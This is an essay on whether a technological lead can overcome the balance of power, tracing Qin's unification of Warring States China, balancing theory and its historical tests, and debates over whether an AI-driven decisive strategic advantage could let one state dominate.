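# Whether a technological lead can overcome the balance of power, from ancient China to advanced AI

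## What the balance of power is and what it would take to end it

In international politics, a balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate all the others. The phrase also names the theory that states tend to restore such a distribution when one of them threatens to upset it. Defenders of the theory point mostly to Europe, where Napoleonic France overran much of the continent before a coalition of rival powers defeated it for good in 1815. In ancient China, however, seven large states (Qin, Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao) fought and bargained for generations until Qin conquered the last of its six rivals in 221 BC and brought them all under one ruler.

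The contrast between ancient China and early modern Europe matters more because the two had much in common. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui describes what they shared: frequent war, the decay of a feudal order, the rise of states with sovereign territory, and long periods in which neighbours defeated would-be conquerors. China appeared to have a working balance of power for more than three hundred years, until one state conquered the rest. The puzzle is what allowed it to succeed. Some writers now think that advanced artificial intelligence could let a state do the same again.

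### States, and what they do about a stronger one

A state system is a group of states that must each take the others into account when deciding what to do. Hui uses the political scientist Jack Levy's definition, in which each member holds centralised power over a territory, obeys no higher secular authority, and shares a web of security relations with the others. She dates the Chinese system from 656 BC, because its members had only then learned enough about one another to fight and ally as a group. She dates the European system from 1495, after a French invasion of Italy had drawn the major powers into one contest. Qin had to conquer only a region, but because today's system covers the whole globe, a state that repeated Qin's feat would have to master every nuclear power.

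No sharp line separates great powers from other states. The closest thing to an agreed test is the definition of a "pole" that *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) adopts. A pole is a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way, and that excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and institutional competence. By this test the world had four or more great powers before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. Hui's explanation of Qin rests largely on institutional competence, which readers tend to overlook.

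When one great power pulls ahead, the others can try to check it, which is called balancing. A state balances externally by allying. In 656 BC, for example, Qi gathered the northern states against Chu, a southern power that kept attacking the smaller state of Zheng. A state balances internally by building up its own strength, as the Soviet Union did when it developed nuclear weapons after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Great powers balance internally much more reliably than externally. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato 2015) found that over the past two centuries they typically avoided allying against one another but consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances.

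Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), use "balancing" only for moves against a state that might come to dominate the whole system, so many alliances don't count. A country that joins the strongest power to hurt a hated neighbour is bandwagoning, which means siding with the stronger state instead of checking it. Some of the smaller countries of East Central Europe bandwagoned with Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Others did nothing and hoped the danger would pass, a policy that Savic and Shirkey call hiding in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017).

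Buck-passing means leaving another state to check the stronger one. When Hitler's army occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that Britain now had its chance to take the lead against Germany. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) repeats this story from Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern theorist of the balance of power. Waltz added that some British and French leaders hoped Germany and Russia would hold each other in check or fight to the finish.

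States are tempted to leave balancing to others because every threatened country gains when somebody stops the strongest one, even if it didn't help. Balancing also requires definite sacrifices now to avoid a harm that may never come. Savic and Shirkey trace the need for balancing to a problem of trust. A rising state may honestly intend no harm, but it cannot bind itself or its next government never to use its new strength. If it could, they argue, the two sides would strike a bargain and nobody would need to balance.

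### Hegemony, a unipolar world and universal domination

One country "dominating" the world can mean very different things. Under hegemony, one state is clearly the strongest and leads, but the others remain independent, so one of them can replace it. Wei held that position in China in the mid-fourth century BC and lost it to Qi in 341 BC, and Qi later lost it too.

Kaufman and colleagues use "hegemony" more strictly, to mean one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. This lets them ask how much of a system a hegemon controls. They place hegemony on a scale, borrowed from the scholar Adam Watson, that runs from full independence through several grades of subordination to a single empire. Much of the disagreement over whether hegemony is common or rare in history depends on which sense an author has in mind.

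An outcome is unipolar when one state or bloc has resources that no other can match, whether or not it rules anybody. Ikenberry and colleagues use unipolarity to describe how capabilities are distributed, and hegemony and empire to describe political relationships, which cannot be inferred from that distribution. Their example is the United States after the Cold War. In 2006 it produced 27.5 percent of world output at current prices and accounted for 46 percent of the world's military spending, at a cost of about 4 percent of its national income. Its military research budget in 2004 was more than six times those of Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. Yet it did not govern Russia or China, and Ikenberry and colleagues grant that other powers could contest American forces in or near their own homelands, especially where nuclear deterrence was credible.

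Universal domination goes much further, because one state conquers or controls every other state in its system, as Qin did. Even Rome, the usual model of a world empire, never quite achieved this. Kaufman and colleagues point out that it still had the Parthian Empire to the east and German and Pictish tribes beyond its frontiers.

American primacy ended the balance of power if the phrase means rough equality among the great powers. But if it means that no state could dominate all the others, the balance held even while the United States outspent every other state, because the United States could not have subdued a nuclear-armed Russia. Ending the balance in this second sense would take a lead large enough to subdue even nuclear-armed rivals.

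### What makes a lead decisive

The usual name for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Because the definition concerns what the holder could do, the balance of power would be over even if a state with this advantage never conquered anyone. The advantage also depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. The entry also distinguishes domination from the power to destroy. A state may be able to wreck its rivals but unable to rule them, particularly if they can hit back.

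Even a very large lead can fall short of this. Mateusz, a writer at the think tank Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger but failed to install or keep the government it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. Its few dozen to few hundred inhabitants have Stone Age technology, have often met outsiders with violence and still live apart from the modern world. The island is a poor comparison because no modern state has much to gain by subduing it, as Mateusz more or less concedes. The wars are better evidence, though they mostly show limits on what the United States was willing to sacrifice and how much harm it was willing to inflict.

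Any account of what "decisive" means should include that limit. The American advocates of an AI race whom Mateusz criticises want their country to be able to impose its values by morally acceptable means. Qin's rulers had no such restriction. The same technical lead might be decisive for a government without scruples but useless to one that has them, so it is hard to say in the abstract how big a lead would be enough.

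A state must also convert a technological lead into usable power. Someone has to turn a laboratory result into weapons, industrial output or intelligence, and the government has to be able to direct these capabilities. Rivals must fail to copy the technology in the meantime, and the remaining advantage must be large enough to make armed opponents give way.

With AI, even the government's role is uncertain, because private firms hold the lead. Adam Segal's Council on Foreign Relations essay *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal also describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply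 chain risk while the armed forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command in China, and he counts the stability of that arrangement among the country's advantages. So a country with the best AI could get less military use from it than the runner-up gets from the second best.

### Why AI has reopened the question

As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China well ahead of everyone else. On these facts alone, AI would look like many earlier military technologies, which one great power acquired first and another soon after.

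The argument has changed because AI may speed up the development of better AI. Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect models to keep improving at predictable rates as they get more data and computing power. If so, superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. Advocates of an American race often add a further step, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems replace people as the main source of progress in AI and each generation builds a stronger successor. Mateusz objects that nobody yet knows what conditions this needs or where it would stop.

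If the advocates are right, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems help build better AI systems and progress accelerates. The balance of power has always depended on rivals having time to catch up, which they might not have in an intelligence explosion. Segal concludes that "middle powers" such as India, Japan and the European Union would never catch up if advanced models learned to improve themselves rapidly while training them still took enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital. It is harder to judge whether the same would hold between the United States and China, since China starts much closer.

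In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Mateusz treats all three as referring to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. That seems right about the ambition, although "superiority" could also describe the United States' position in 2006, which was not decisive.

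Theorists in Waltz's tradition would expect rivals of a country that pulled ahead in AI to respond as rivals of earlier front-runners did, by arming, copying and, if necessary, forming alliances until they had checked it. Hui holds that a state can overcome that resistance if it organises itself better than its rivals, divides them and acts ruthlessly, and that domination is no less possible than balance. Aschenbrenner and those who agree with him think a state could overcome it mainly through a large enough technological advantage. Critics such as Mateusz can accept that such an advantage is possible in principle and still doubt that the United States could gain one soon enough to matter.

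These positions differ on five points. The first is mobilisation, which is closest to Hui's argument. She thinks Qin won because it could put more of its people and wealth to use than its rivals could, and AI might change what there is to mobilise if machines can do the work of soldiers, engineers and officials. The second is whether any past technical lead was enough to dominate a system of capable opponents. The third is imitation, because even a very large lead gives little advantage if a competitor has the same technology a few months later, unless the leader needs only a few months. The fourth is alliances, because rivals who can see the lead coming might combine against the leader, attack before the lead matures, or each wait for another to act. The fifth is control, because a state that overcame all the other obstacles would still have to make opponents with nuclear weapons obey.

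## The view that rivals restore the balance, and how often they have

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from anarchy, meaning that no government stands above the states. A state that wants to survive must therefore defend itself, and it has most reason to fear the strongest state. So it arms or finds allies, and it copies whatever made that state strong, since a state that falls too far behind may disappear. A balance can form even if no state wants one and each is seeking all the power it can, much as competition keeps prices down in a market where each firm is trying to make money.

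Waltz concluded that in any system of independent states, "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another". As Hui points out, he even cited China's Warring States, the system that Qin ended, as evidence that competing states behave alike everywhere.

### Why a bid for domination should fail

Jack Levy holds that the balancing mechanism "almost always works successfully to avoid hegemony", because states that want to expand either expect a blocking coalition and hold back, or go ahead and lose to one. Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler are the usual examples of rulers who went ahead. Rulers who held back are much harder to identify because they left no war to count, so a tally of coalitions understates how often the fear of one deterred expansion. This also makes Levy's claim hard to refute, since both a peaceful decade and a great war are consistent with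 it.

Robert Gilpin argues in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state which keeps expanding eventually pays more for each new conquest and gets less from it. His argument would hold even if rivals never made an alliance. Much of the extra cost of conquest comes from distance. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate at which a state's power declines with distance from home the loss-of-strength gradient.

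Suppose an attacker has 100 units of strength at home and loses 5 for every 100 kilometres its army marches. A defender with 60 units at home is safe if it is more than 800 kilometres away. If the attacker doubles its strength at home to 200, its reach grows to 2,800 kilometres. If it stays at 100 units but better transport halves the strength it loses along the way, its reach grows to 1,600 kilometres. A technical lead can increase strength at home or reduce the loss over distance, so Gilpin's limit can shift a long way when technology changes.

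After winning the war, the conqueror also has to govern people who resent its rule, and Gilpin argues that this often drains its economy. Past a certain point, each new province weakens the conqueror.

Kaufman and colleagues add a third obstacle, which they take from the historian Ludwig Dehio. When a state grew dangerously strong in the middle of Europe, powers on the edge came in to stop it, above all Russia and later the United States. An expanding empire may even create such opponents, because pushing into the lands of tribes that had lived outside the system gives them a reason to organise their own states.

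### Europe on land and at sea

Levy and William Thompson tested the claim, first in a 2005 study of Europe from 1495 to 1999. Some state is always the strongest, but the others don't always ally against it, so a test that counted every leader as a threat would reject the theory. So they separated leading land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe from leaders that were merely ahead.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leaders. This is good evidence for Levy's mechanism, but it gives less support to the view that states balance against whichever state is strongest, because a leader could apparently gain considerable power before the others combined.

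Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied great-power alliances with and against the leading sea power in the wider maritime system over the same five centuries. Coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe but much less frequent at sea. Contrary to a simple theory of balancing, the more naval strength one state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Alliances with the leading sea power were more common and larger than alliances against it.

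They attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a frontier, seize land and replace a government. A navy on its own can do very little of that to another great power. The leading sea power usually wants markets, and it keeps a fleet to protect its trade. *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a political scientist's post on the blog American Power, reprints the core of their argument. It includes a 1915 remark by the writer Norman Angell, explaining why the world feared German militarism more than British sea power: "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does."

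Weaker powers also had positive reasons to side with the Dutch in the seventeenth century, the British in the eighteenth and nineteenth, or the Americans more recently. They wanted help against a neighboring land power, a share in the trade that the sea power protected, or a place on the winning side of a coming war. Sea powers were more of a danger to one another than to the big land powers. On this reading, the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War needs no special theory.

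The explanation covers only great powers. Levy and Thompson say that sea powers did not generally threaten the territory of other leading states in the more developed regions, but Britain did conquer India. A sea power left its peers alone partly because it could not have subdued them without unacceptable losses. If it had gained the means to do so, the fact that states had not balanced against it before would have been a poor guide to what came next.

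A country that led in AI might look to its rivals like a sea power for some time, rich, useful to trade with and unlikely to invade anybody. If its lead later let it disarm them, they would face something closer to a land power, with less warning than Europe had of Louis XIV. Levy and Thompson's record includes no leader that changed from one kind of threat to the other so quickly. Levy and Thompson also think that the European and maritime patterns came from a distinctive set of arrangements and probably do not carry over to other systems.

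### Eight cases from outside modern Europe

Waltz and his predecessors built the theory largely to explain modern Europe. European evidence can count against it but cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, therefore tested it in other places and earlier times. The nine scholars, including Hui, reported on eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years. Kaufman and colleagues edited the book that contains the studies.

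Kaufman and colleagues tested balance-of-power theory in two ways. If the theory is right about the outcome, most systems should have had two or more great powers most of the time. If it is right only about behaviour, states should have allied, armed and copied the leader, even though something else overwhelmed their efforts. On the outcome, they conclude that the result "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". The cases are more mixed on behaviour.

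Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, faced a coalition of about a dozen kings, led by Damascus, in 853 BC. They fought its army at Qarqar in Syria and slowed its advance. About a century later Tiglath-Pileser III reorganised the Assyrian army and provinces, and his successors subdued every major power from Egypt to the Persian Gulf. They never found a lasting way to govern Babylonia, which kept rebelling. In 612 BC, more than a century after a coalition would have helped them most, the Babylonians and the Medes, a people from Iran, together destroyed Nineveh, the Assyrian capital.

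Balancing clearly succeeded once in Greece. In 480 and 479 BC some thirty Greek cities held off a Persian invasion, although others, including Thebes, sided with Persia. Richard Little, who wrote the chapter on Greece, found that the Hellespont and the Aegean Sea were also an important barrier to the Persians, so the alliance was not the only reason the invasion failed. A later attempt to balance helped Rome dominate the Greek world. Around 200 BC Rhodes and Pergamon asked the Romans for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome beat Philip, then the Seleucid Empire in Asia, and within about thirty-five years had abolished the Macedonian monarchy. Kaufman and colleagues observe that where several states might each become dominant, a move against one can clear the way for another.

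In northern India the kingdom of Magadha defeated the Vajjian confederacy, a league of republics. According to Buddhist tradition, a minister of Magadha had first set the clans against one another. The Maurya dynasty later built an empire from Magadha that covered most of the subcontinent, except the far south, under Ashoka, who died in 232 BC. In Mexico the Aztecs dominated most of their neighbours but never subdued Tlaxcala, which then helped the Spanish invaders destroy the Aztec empire.

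East Asia between 1300 and 1900 fits Waltz's theory least well, because hardly any state seems to have tried to balance. China was much stronger than its neighbours for most of that time, yet Korea and Vietnam acknowledged its higher rank and built no lasting alliance against it. In his chapter, David Kang explains this partly by China's size, trade, the influence of Chinese identity and a shared acceptance that states had ranks. A strong state may not alarm neighbours who regard it as entitled to lead. Scholars of the English School, a tradition that stresses the shared ideas of a society of states, think that Europe's balance, by contrast, lasted partly because Europeans approved of balance.

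Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that their findings are inconsistent with any theory that state systems tend towards balance. Kaufman and colleagues argue that whether a system is balanced or hegemonic depends to a considerable extent on administration. Empires grow larger and last longer when their rulers learn better ways to govern them and can move messages and people faster. A conqueror that can tax and recruit in a new province comes out of each war stronger, so power accumulates. Rivals could copy the new methods, but influential people inside each state resist reform because it takes away their privileges. The arrival of new powers from outside favours balance, and so does strong local loyalty, which makes populations more likely to rebel.

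Kaufman and colleagues found that geography had no consistent effect in their cases. Mountains may have kept the Greeks divided, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran. The sea hindered Persia but gave Rome an easy route. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the effect of terrain always depends on the technology people have for crossing it.

How far these cases damage the theory depends on how one defines dominance, and on whether one counts how systems ended or how many years they spent in balance. Kaufman and colleagues class a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it, so Rome counts as dominant despite its unconquered neighbours. Qin went much further than that standard requires. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, calls multipolarity, meaning a system with several great powers, the most common structure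 in history, and gives Warring States China as an example. That is compatible with Hui's account of how the system ended, because a theory about what usually holds from year to year can be roughly right about a system in which six states eventually disappeared.

The cases are also old. Gilpin stressed the costs of conquest, but he thought the recurrent pattern in every civilisation he knew of was for one state to unify the system. He attributed this to farming, because when wealth came from agricultural land, a state grew richer and stronger in proportion to the land it took. A larger state could also provide security at a lower cost per head and stop neighbours from charging tolls on its trade. Scholars dispute whether conquest is still profitable in an industrial economy. Peter Liberman argues that it can be, while Stephen Brooks argues that a modern conqueror usually spends more on holding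 territory than it gains. If Brooks is right, one state would now find it harder to absorb the rest than the ancient cases suggest.

The ancient record also makes a return to balance look more likely today than it is. Several systems recovered their balance because a new power entered from outside, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. The present system already covers the whole planet, so no outside power is left to enter it.

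### Why threatened states often fail to combine

States are tempted to leave balancing to others, which is one case of a general problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. This temptation can stop a coalition from forming even when every threatened state would gain from one.

Six states face a seventh that is growing dangerously strong. Blocking it takes any four of the six acting together. If a coalition blocks it, each of the six gains 10, including those that stayed out. Each state that joins gives up 4, whether or not the coalition succeeds.

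If nobody joins, the rising power wins and each state gets 0. This outcome is stable because a state that joined alone would lose 4 and block nothing. If exactly four join, each member gets 10 minus 4, which is 6, and the two outsiders get 10. This outcome is also stable. A member that left would reduce the coalition to three and its own payoff from 6 to 0, and an outsider that joined would lose 4 and gain nothing, because the coalition already succeeds without it.

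The states, the danger and the stakes are the same in both situations. Waltz's theory predicts the second, but nothing in the structure of the system favors it over the first. There are also fifteen possible coalitions of four among the six states, and each state would prefer one of the five that would succeed without it.

Goodwill does not solve this. Joining changes the result only if exactly three of the other five states join, so it is worth the cost only when a state thinks the chance of that is above 40 percent. If a state thinks each of the others will join with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly three do is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)². This chance peaks at about 35 percent, when *p* is 0.6, so joining is not worth the cost at any value of *p*. When a state is pessimistic about the others, it expects too few to join for its money to make a difference, and when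 it is optimistic, it expects enough to join without it.

Particular states need some way of learning that the coalition depends on them. They might learn it at a conference, or from a leading power that organises the others. They can also learn it over time. If the six declare in public, one after another, and keep their word, the first two will decline and the last four will all join, because by then there is nobody left to wait for. Buck-passing in this version still ends in a coalition, but a late one. Assyria's neighbours and Napoleon's had enough time to form a coalition late, but it is much less clear that the rivals of a state with a fast-growing technical lead would.

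If joining costs 3 instead of 4, a state needs only a 30 percent chance of being the decisive fourth member, and some states will join on their own judgement. Kaufman and colleagues argue that geography matters too. The neighbours of a rising power have the most to lose and can fight from their own defences, so they should balance more readily than distant states that must ship an army first. Weak states have the least reason to try, because their help would hardly affect the result. A rising power needs to persuade only three of the six states to stay out, because the other three cannot block it.

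The example also assumes that each state fears only the strongest one. Frendem thinks this is the main error in theories descended from Waltz. Great powers lose territory to neighbours far more often than any state tries to dominate them all. Austria, Prussia and Russia, for example, divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, though none of them dominated Europe. A state that sends its army against a potential hegemon has fewer troops to defend itself against a hostile neighbour, which may ally with the hegemon.

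In Frendem's account a state therefore compares two risks. It balances if doing so leaves it reasonably safe from its neighbours and siding with the strongest power would invite a bid for hegemony. It bandwagons if balancing would expose it to its neighbours and siding with the strongest power is unlikely to invite such a bid. If both risks are serious, it mixes the two strategies. He tested the theory on European politics from 1683 to 1913 and reports that it predicts the choices of individual states well. His cases all come from Europe, where potential hegemons eventually lost, so they cannot show what happens to a system when too many states judge their neighbours to be the greater danger. One possible outcome is what happened in Mexico, where the Tlaxcalans sided with the Spanish against the Aztecs and Spain came to rule both.

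### What the theory's defenders reply

No coalition had formed against the United States, but Waltz (2000), in the journal *International Security*, maintained that the balance would return and that the theory could not predict when. He called the state of the world at the time "unnatural". A prediction without a date can still be useful, as a doctor may know that a patient will relapse without knowing the month. But it gives little protection to people who live before the balance returns, and it makes the theory nearly impossible to test. Assyria's fall would count as a success for the theory even though its victims had been under its rule for generations.

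A better reply is that great powers defend themselves mainly by arming, so scholars who count alliances, as Levy and Thompson do, are counting the wrong thing. Parent and Rosato find that great powers arm far more readily than they ally, and argue that Waltz's theory, properly read, predicts this. The six-state example doesn't count against this reply, because a state that arms itself keeps most of the benefit and does not need three partners.

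If balance depends on each state matching the leader from its own resources, some state must be large enough to do so and quick enough to copy what the leader has. Great powers usually were in the two centuries that Parent and Rosato study, but their evidence cannot show whether a rival could still catch up during an intelligence explosion.

Other realists defended the theory by counting more kinds of behaviour as balancing. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that states unwilling to form a military alliance against the United States were using "soft balancing", meaning milder steps to restrain it. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that such behaviour looks the same as ordinary diplomatic friction. Their argument seems stronger, because if a hostile vote at the United Nations is balancing, then states always balance, and the word no longer identifies behaviour that could stop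 a conqueror.

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books including the one by Kaufman and colleagues, Daniel Nexon of Georgetown University judged that even a broader notion of balancing could not protect the theory from the accumulating evidence against it. He restated this verdict in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive but a weak one perhaps can. The weak version keeps the pressures Waltz described, so states still worry about relative power, arm themselves, and sometimes form alliances or copy one another, but it drops his prediction that these pressures will produce a balance.

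Nexon doubted that this defense helped realists much, because even rival realists, who expect one state to dominate, agree that relative power matters. But the weak version is the useful one for judging whether a lead can last. It gives good reason to expect that a leader's rivals would try to catch up, but leaves open whether they would succeed, partly because that also depends on the leader's own conduct, which Waltz largely left out.

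## The view that a well-organised state can overcome the balance, and how Qin did so

Victoria Hui accepts that threatened states tend to resist and that conquest tends to get harder the further it goes, two obstacles she calls the "logic of balancing". But she argues that a ruler who wants to dominate can work against both through diplomacy that divides enemies, ruthless tactics, and reforms that draw more soldiers and revenue from the state's own people. She calls this the "logic of domination". Because each side adjusts to what the other does, Hui thinks the same kind of system can end in a balance or under one ruler.

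### How a state might overcome the balance

An ambitious state can divide a coalition instead of defeating it whole, because the members are already tempted to leave the resistance to one another. It can offer one member land, promise another peace, and attack whoever is left. For tactics, Hui draws on Machiavelli and on Sunzi's *Art of War*, the classic Chinese military text. Deceit can win territory without a battle, and destroying an enemy's army prevents it from taking revenge. Both tactics spare the attacker's men and money, which makes the next conquest easier.

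Reforms matter most in Hui's account. Waltz treats a state's efforts to build its own strength as self-protection, but Hui points out that the same army can conquer. She distinguishes two ways of raising an army. Under self-strengthening reforms, a government improves its own administration. It conscripts its subjects, taxes them through its own officials, and appoints those officials for their ability. Under self-weakening expedients, it relies on middlemen. It hires mercenary captains, borrows from financiers, lets private contractors collect its taxes, and sells public offices. In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, Hui explains that she took the term "self-strengthening" from a reform movement late in China's last dynasty and from a classical slogan, "rich country and strong army".

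Expedients are faster and easier to carry out than reforms, but reforms leave the state stronger for the next war. A king who signs away next year's taxes can pay his troops this month, but next year he will have no taxes and must borrow again. His captains may mutiny or join the enemy when the money runs out, and officials who bought their posts will steal public funds.

A reformed state can supply an army far from home and govern what that army takes. If it can also tax and conscript its new subjects, each conquest helps to provide money and soldiers for the next. The state needs allies less, and allies would want a share of the land and might desert. Hui borrows the term "positive feedback" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a process in which a change sets off pressures for more change in the same direction. Waltz expected a change to set off pressures in the opposite direction.

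Hui's theory allows either outcome, so it is as hard to refute as Levy's claim that balancing almost always works. Its value depends on whether the means she names made the difference in particular cases, above all in Qin's.

### Three centuries of working balances

For most of its history the Chinese system behaved as Waltz would expect. Qi and its northern allies checked Chu in 656 BC, and Jin did so again in 632 BC. Jin and Chu led rival camps for almost a century, but neither could subdue the other, so they made peace in 546 BC. Wu, Chu's south-eastern neighbour, captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, but Chu drove the invaders out with Qin's help. Wu had overreached, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473 BC. Twenty years later three ruling clans split Jin into Han, Wei and Zhao. Wei became the strongest state, but when it attacked Zhao in 354 BC and Han in 344 BC, Qi intervened and defeated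 it both times.

In *The Dynamics of International Politics in Ancient China* (2005), a chapter of her book, Hui compares the length of this stable period with that of the entire early modern European system. An observer in 350 BC would have had three hundred years of evidence that bids for domination fail.

Qin took little part in the early wars among the great powers. It lay on the western edge of the system and mostly defended itself, and both sides sought its help during the long contest between Jin and Chu. Between 419 and 385 BC it lost large tracts on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei. Hui counts 161 wars involving at least one great power from 656 to 357 BC, and Qin began only 11, about one every 27 years.

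### The reforms that began in 356 BC

Lord Xiao, the ruler who changed this, invited foreign advisers to propose ways of strengthening Qin. One of them was Shang Yang, from the tiny state of Wey, who had first sought a post in the powerful state of Wei but failed to advance there. Pines (2024), in *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang*, describes how he won a court debate against conservative ministers in 359 BC and became chief minister. Hui dates the start of the reforms to 356 BC.

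Qin's government had to know whom it ruled before it could do much else, so it divided its territory into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, and registered the population household by household. Officials could then use the registers to allot a man a farm, tax his crops and conscript him without a nobleman's permission. According to Hui's *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, Qin also made its subjects watch one another and held them collectively responsible for offences.

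Qin granted land to all registered men and taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence. One historian estimates that the government took nearly two-thirds of a household's output, though Hui warns that nobody has studied the total burden systematically. Conscription was universal, and a professional elite force fought alongside the conscripts.

To make peasants fight, Qin replaced the old aristocratic ranks with ranks of merit, eventually twenty of them, open to most men whatever their birth. Pines explains that soldiers earned the eight lowest ranks by feats in war, above all by cutting off enemy heads, though a rich man could buy one with grain. Each rank brought privileges, such as the right to farm a certain amount of land, have slaves to help work it, or buy off certain punishments. An heir usually started one or two ranks below his father, so a family lost status if it stopped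 earning ranks. Soldiers who deserted, surrendered or were defeated faced torture or death.

These measures broke the power of the hereditary nobility, which in other states stood between the ruler and his subjects. Hui describes a bargain in which several rulers of the period gave their peasants land in return for taxes, labour and military service. Qin's subjects had little say in the terms, but they got land, and a peasant who fought well could rise socially, which his grandfather could not have done.

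Most of what people know about Shang Yang comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than two centuries after Shang Yang's death and, as Pines warns, mixed in later legend. Excavated texts confirm some of the details. Pines also thinks it very likely that some of the reforms began before Shang Yang arrived and that many matured only after his death. Lord Xiao died in 338 BC, and his successor's government soon executed Shang Yang on a charge of plotting rebellion but kept the reforms. So 356 BC is best understood as the start of a programme that took generations.

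Qin started wars much more often after it reformed its institutions. Hui counts 95 wars involving great powers from 356 to 221 BC. Qin began 51 of them, roughly one every two and a half years and ten times its earlier rate, and won 47. This increase does not prove that the reforms caused the victories, because successful wars also brought land and people that made later wars easier to win. But Qin had little to build on before the reforms, having just lost territory to Wei.

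### How Qin made conquest cheap and kept its enemies apart

Most of Qin's rivals lay far to the east, so it seized nearby territory first and used it as a base for the next campaign. The attacker in the earlier example, with 100 units of strength at home, can beat a defender with 60 only within 800 kilometres. If it first conquers a province 500 kilometres away and can supply its whole army from there, it can beat the same defender up to 1,300 kilometres from home. The attacker needs no new weapon, but it must govern the province well enough to feed an army from it, which is why Hui ties Qin's strategy to its administration.

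Qin used deception when force looked risky. In 341 BC it attacked Wei just after Qi had badly defeated it. Qin's commander was unsure of winning, so he invited his opponent to peace talks, took him prisoner and seized territory with little fighting.

In 312 BC Qi and Chu, the two strongest states, were allies. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land if he would abandon Qi. Chu broke the alliance, but Qin then handed over only 6 *li*. The king of Chu was furious and attacked Qin twice, badly prepared, and lost both times while Qi stayed out of the fighting. By the end Chu had lost 600 *li* and two cities. A *li* was about half a kilometre, and historians disagree about whether the 600 meant 600 square *li*, which is smaller than many modern cities, or a square 600 *li* on each side, which is larger than Austria. The story is neat enough to suggest that a storyteller shaped it,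 so Chu's defeats are better evidence than the trick that supposedly led to them.

Diplomats of the time called the policy of uniting the weaker states against Qin *hezong*, and Qin's effort to split them *lianheng*. Zhang Yi, a strategist who advised Qin's king, called *hezong* impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money".

The record mostly supports him. Qin fought 51 wars of expansion and faced only eight allied responses. It defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did not do enough damage to stop its rise. Its six rivals also kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Hui thinks this is an undercount because she leaves out wars between states that had already lost their great-power status. Each war between rivals gave Qin a chance to attack a state whose army was busy elsewhere.

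Hu (2015), in *A Quantitative Study of Alliance Structures in the Warring States*, a master's thesis in economics, worked out which of the seven states were allied in each year from 453 to 221 BC. Seven states can group themselves in 877 ways, including all standing alone, and Hu found only 26 of these in the record. By far the most common was no alliance at all, in 146 of the 233 years. Well over half of those years fell in the period before 362 BC, when Qin threatened nobody, so this is weaker evidence against balancing than it looks. Still, an alliance against Qin would have been a departure from habit.

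### Why the danger became clear so late

For most of its rise, Qin was not the obvious threat. Qi had taken the lead from Wei in 341 BC, and by Hui's reckoning Qin caught up with Qi only in 288 BC. Every great power was seizing land where it could, so Qin's seizures did not stand out. Its reforms did not look alarming either, because they extended what other states had already done. In the mid-fourth century Qin announced that it only wanted its old place among the great powers, which was believable because it had lost so much to Wei.

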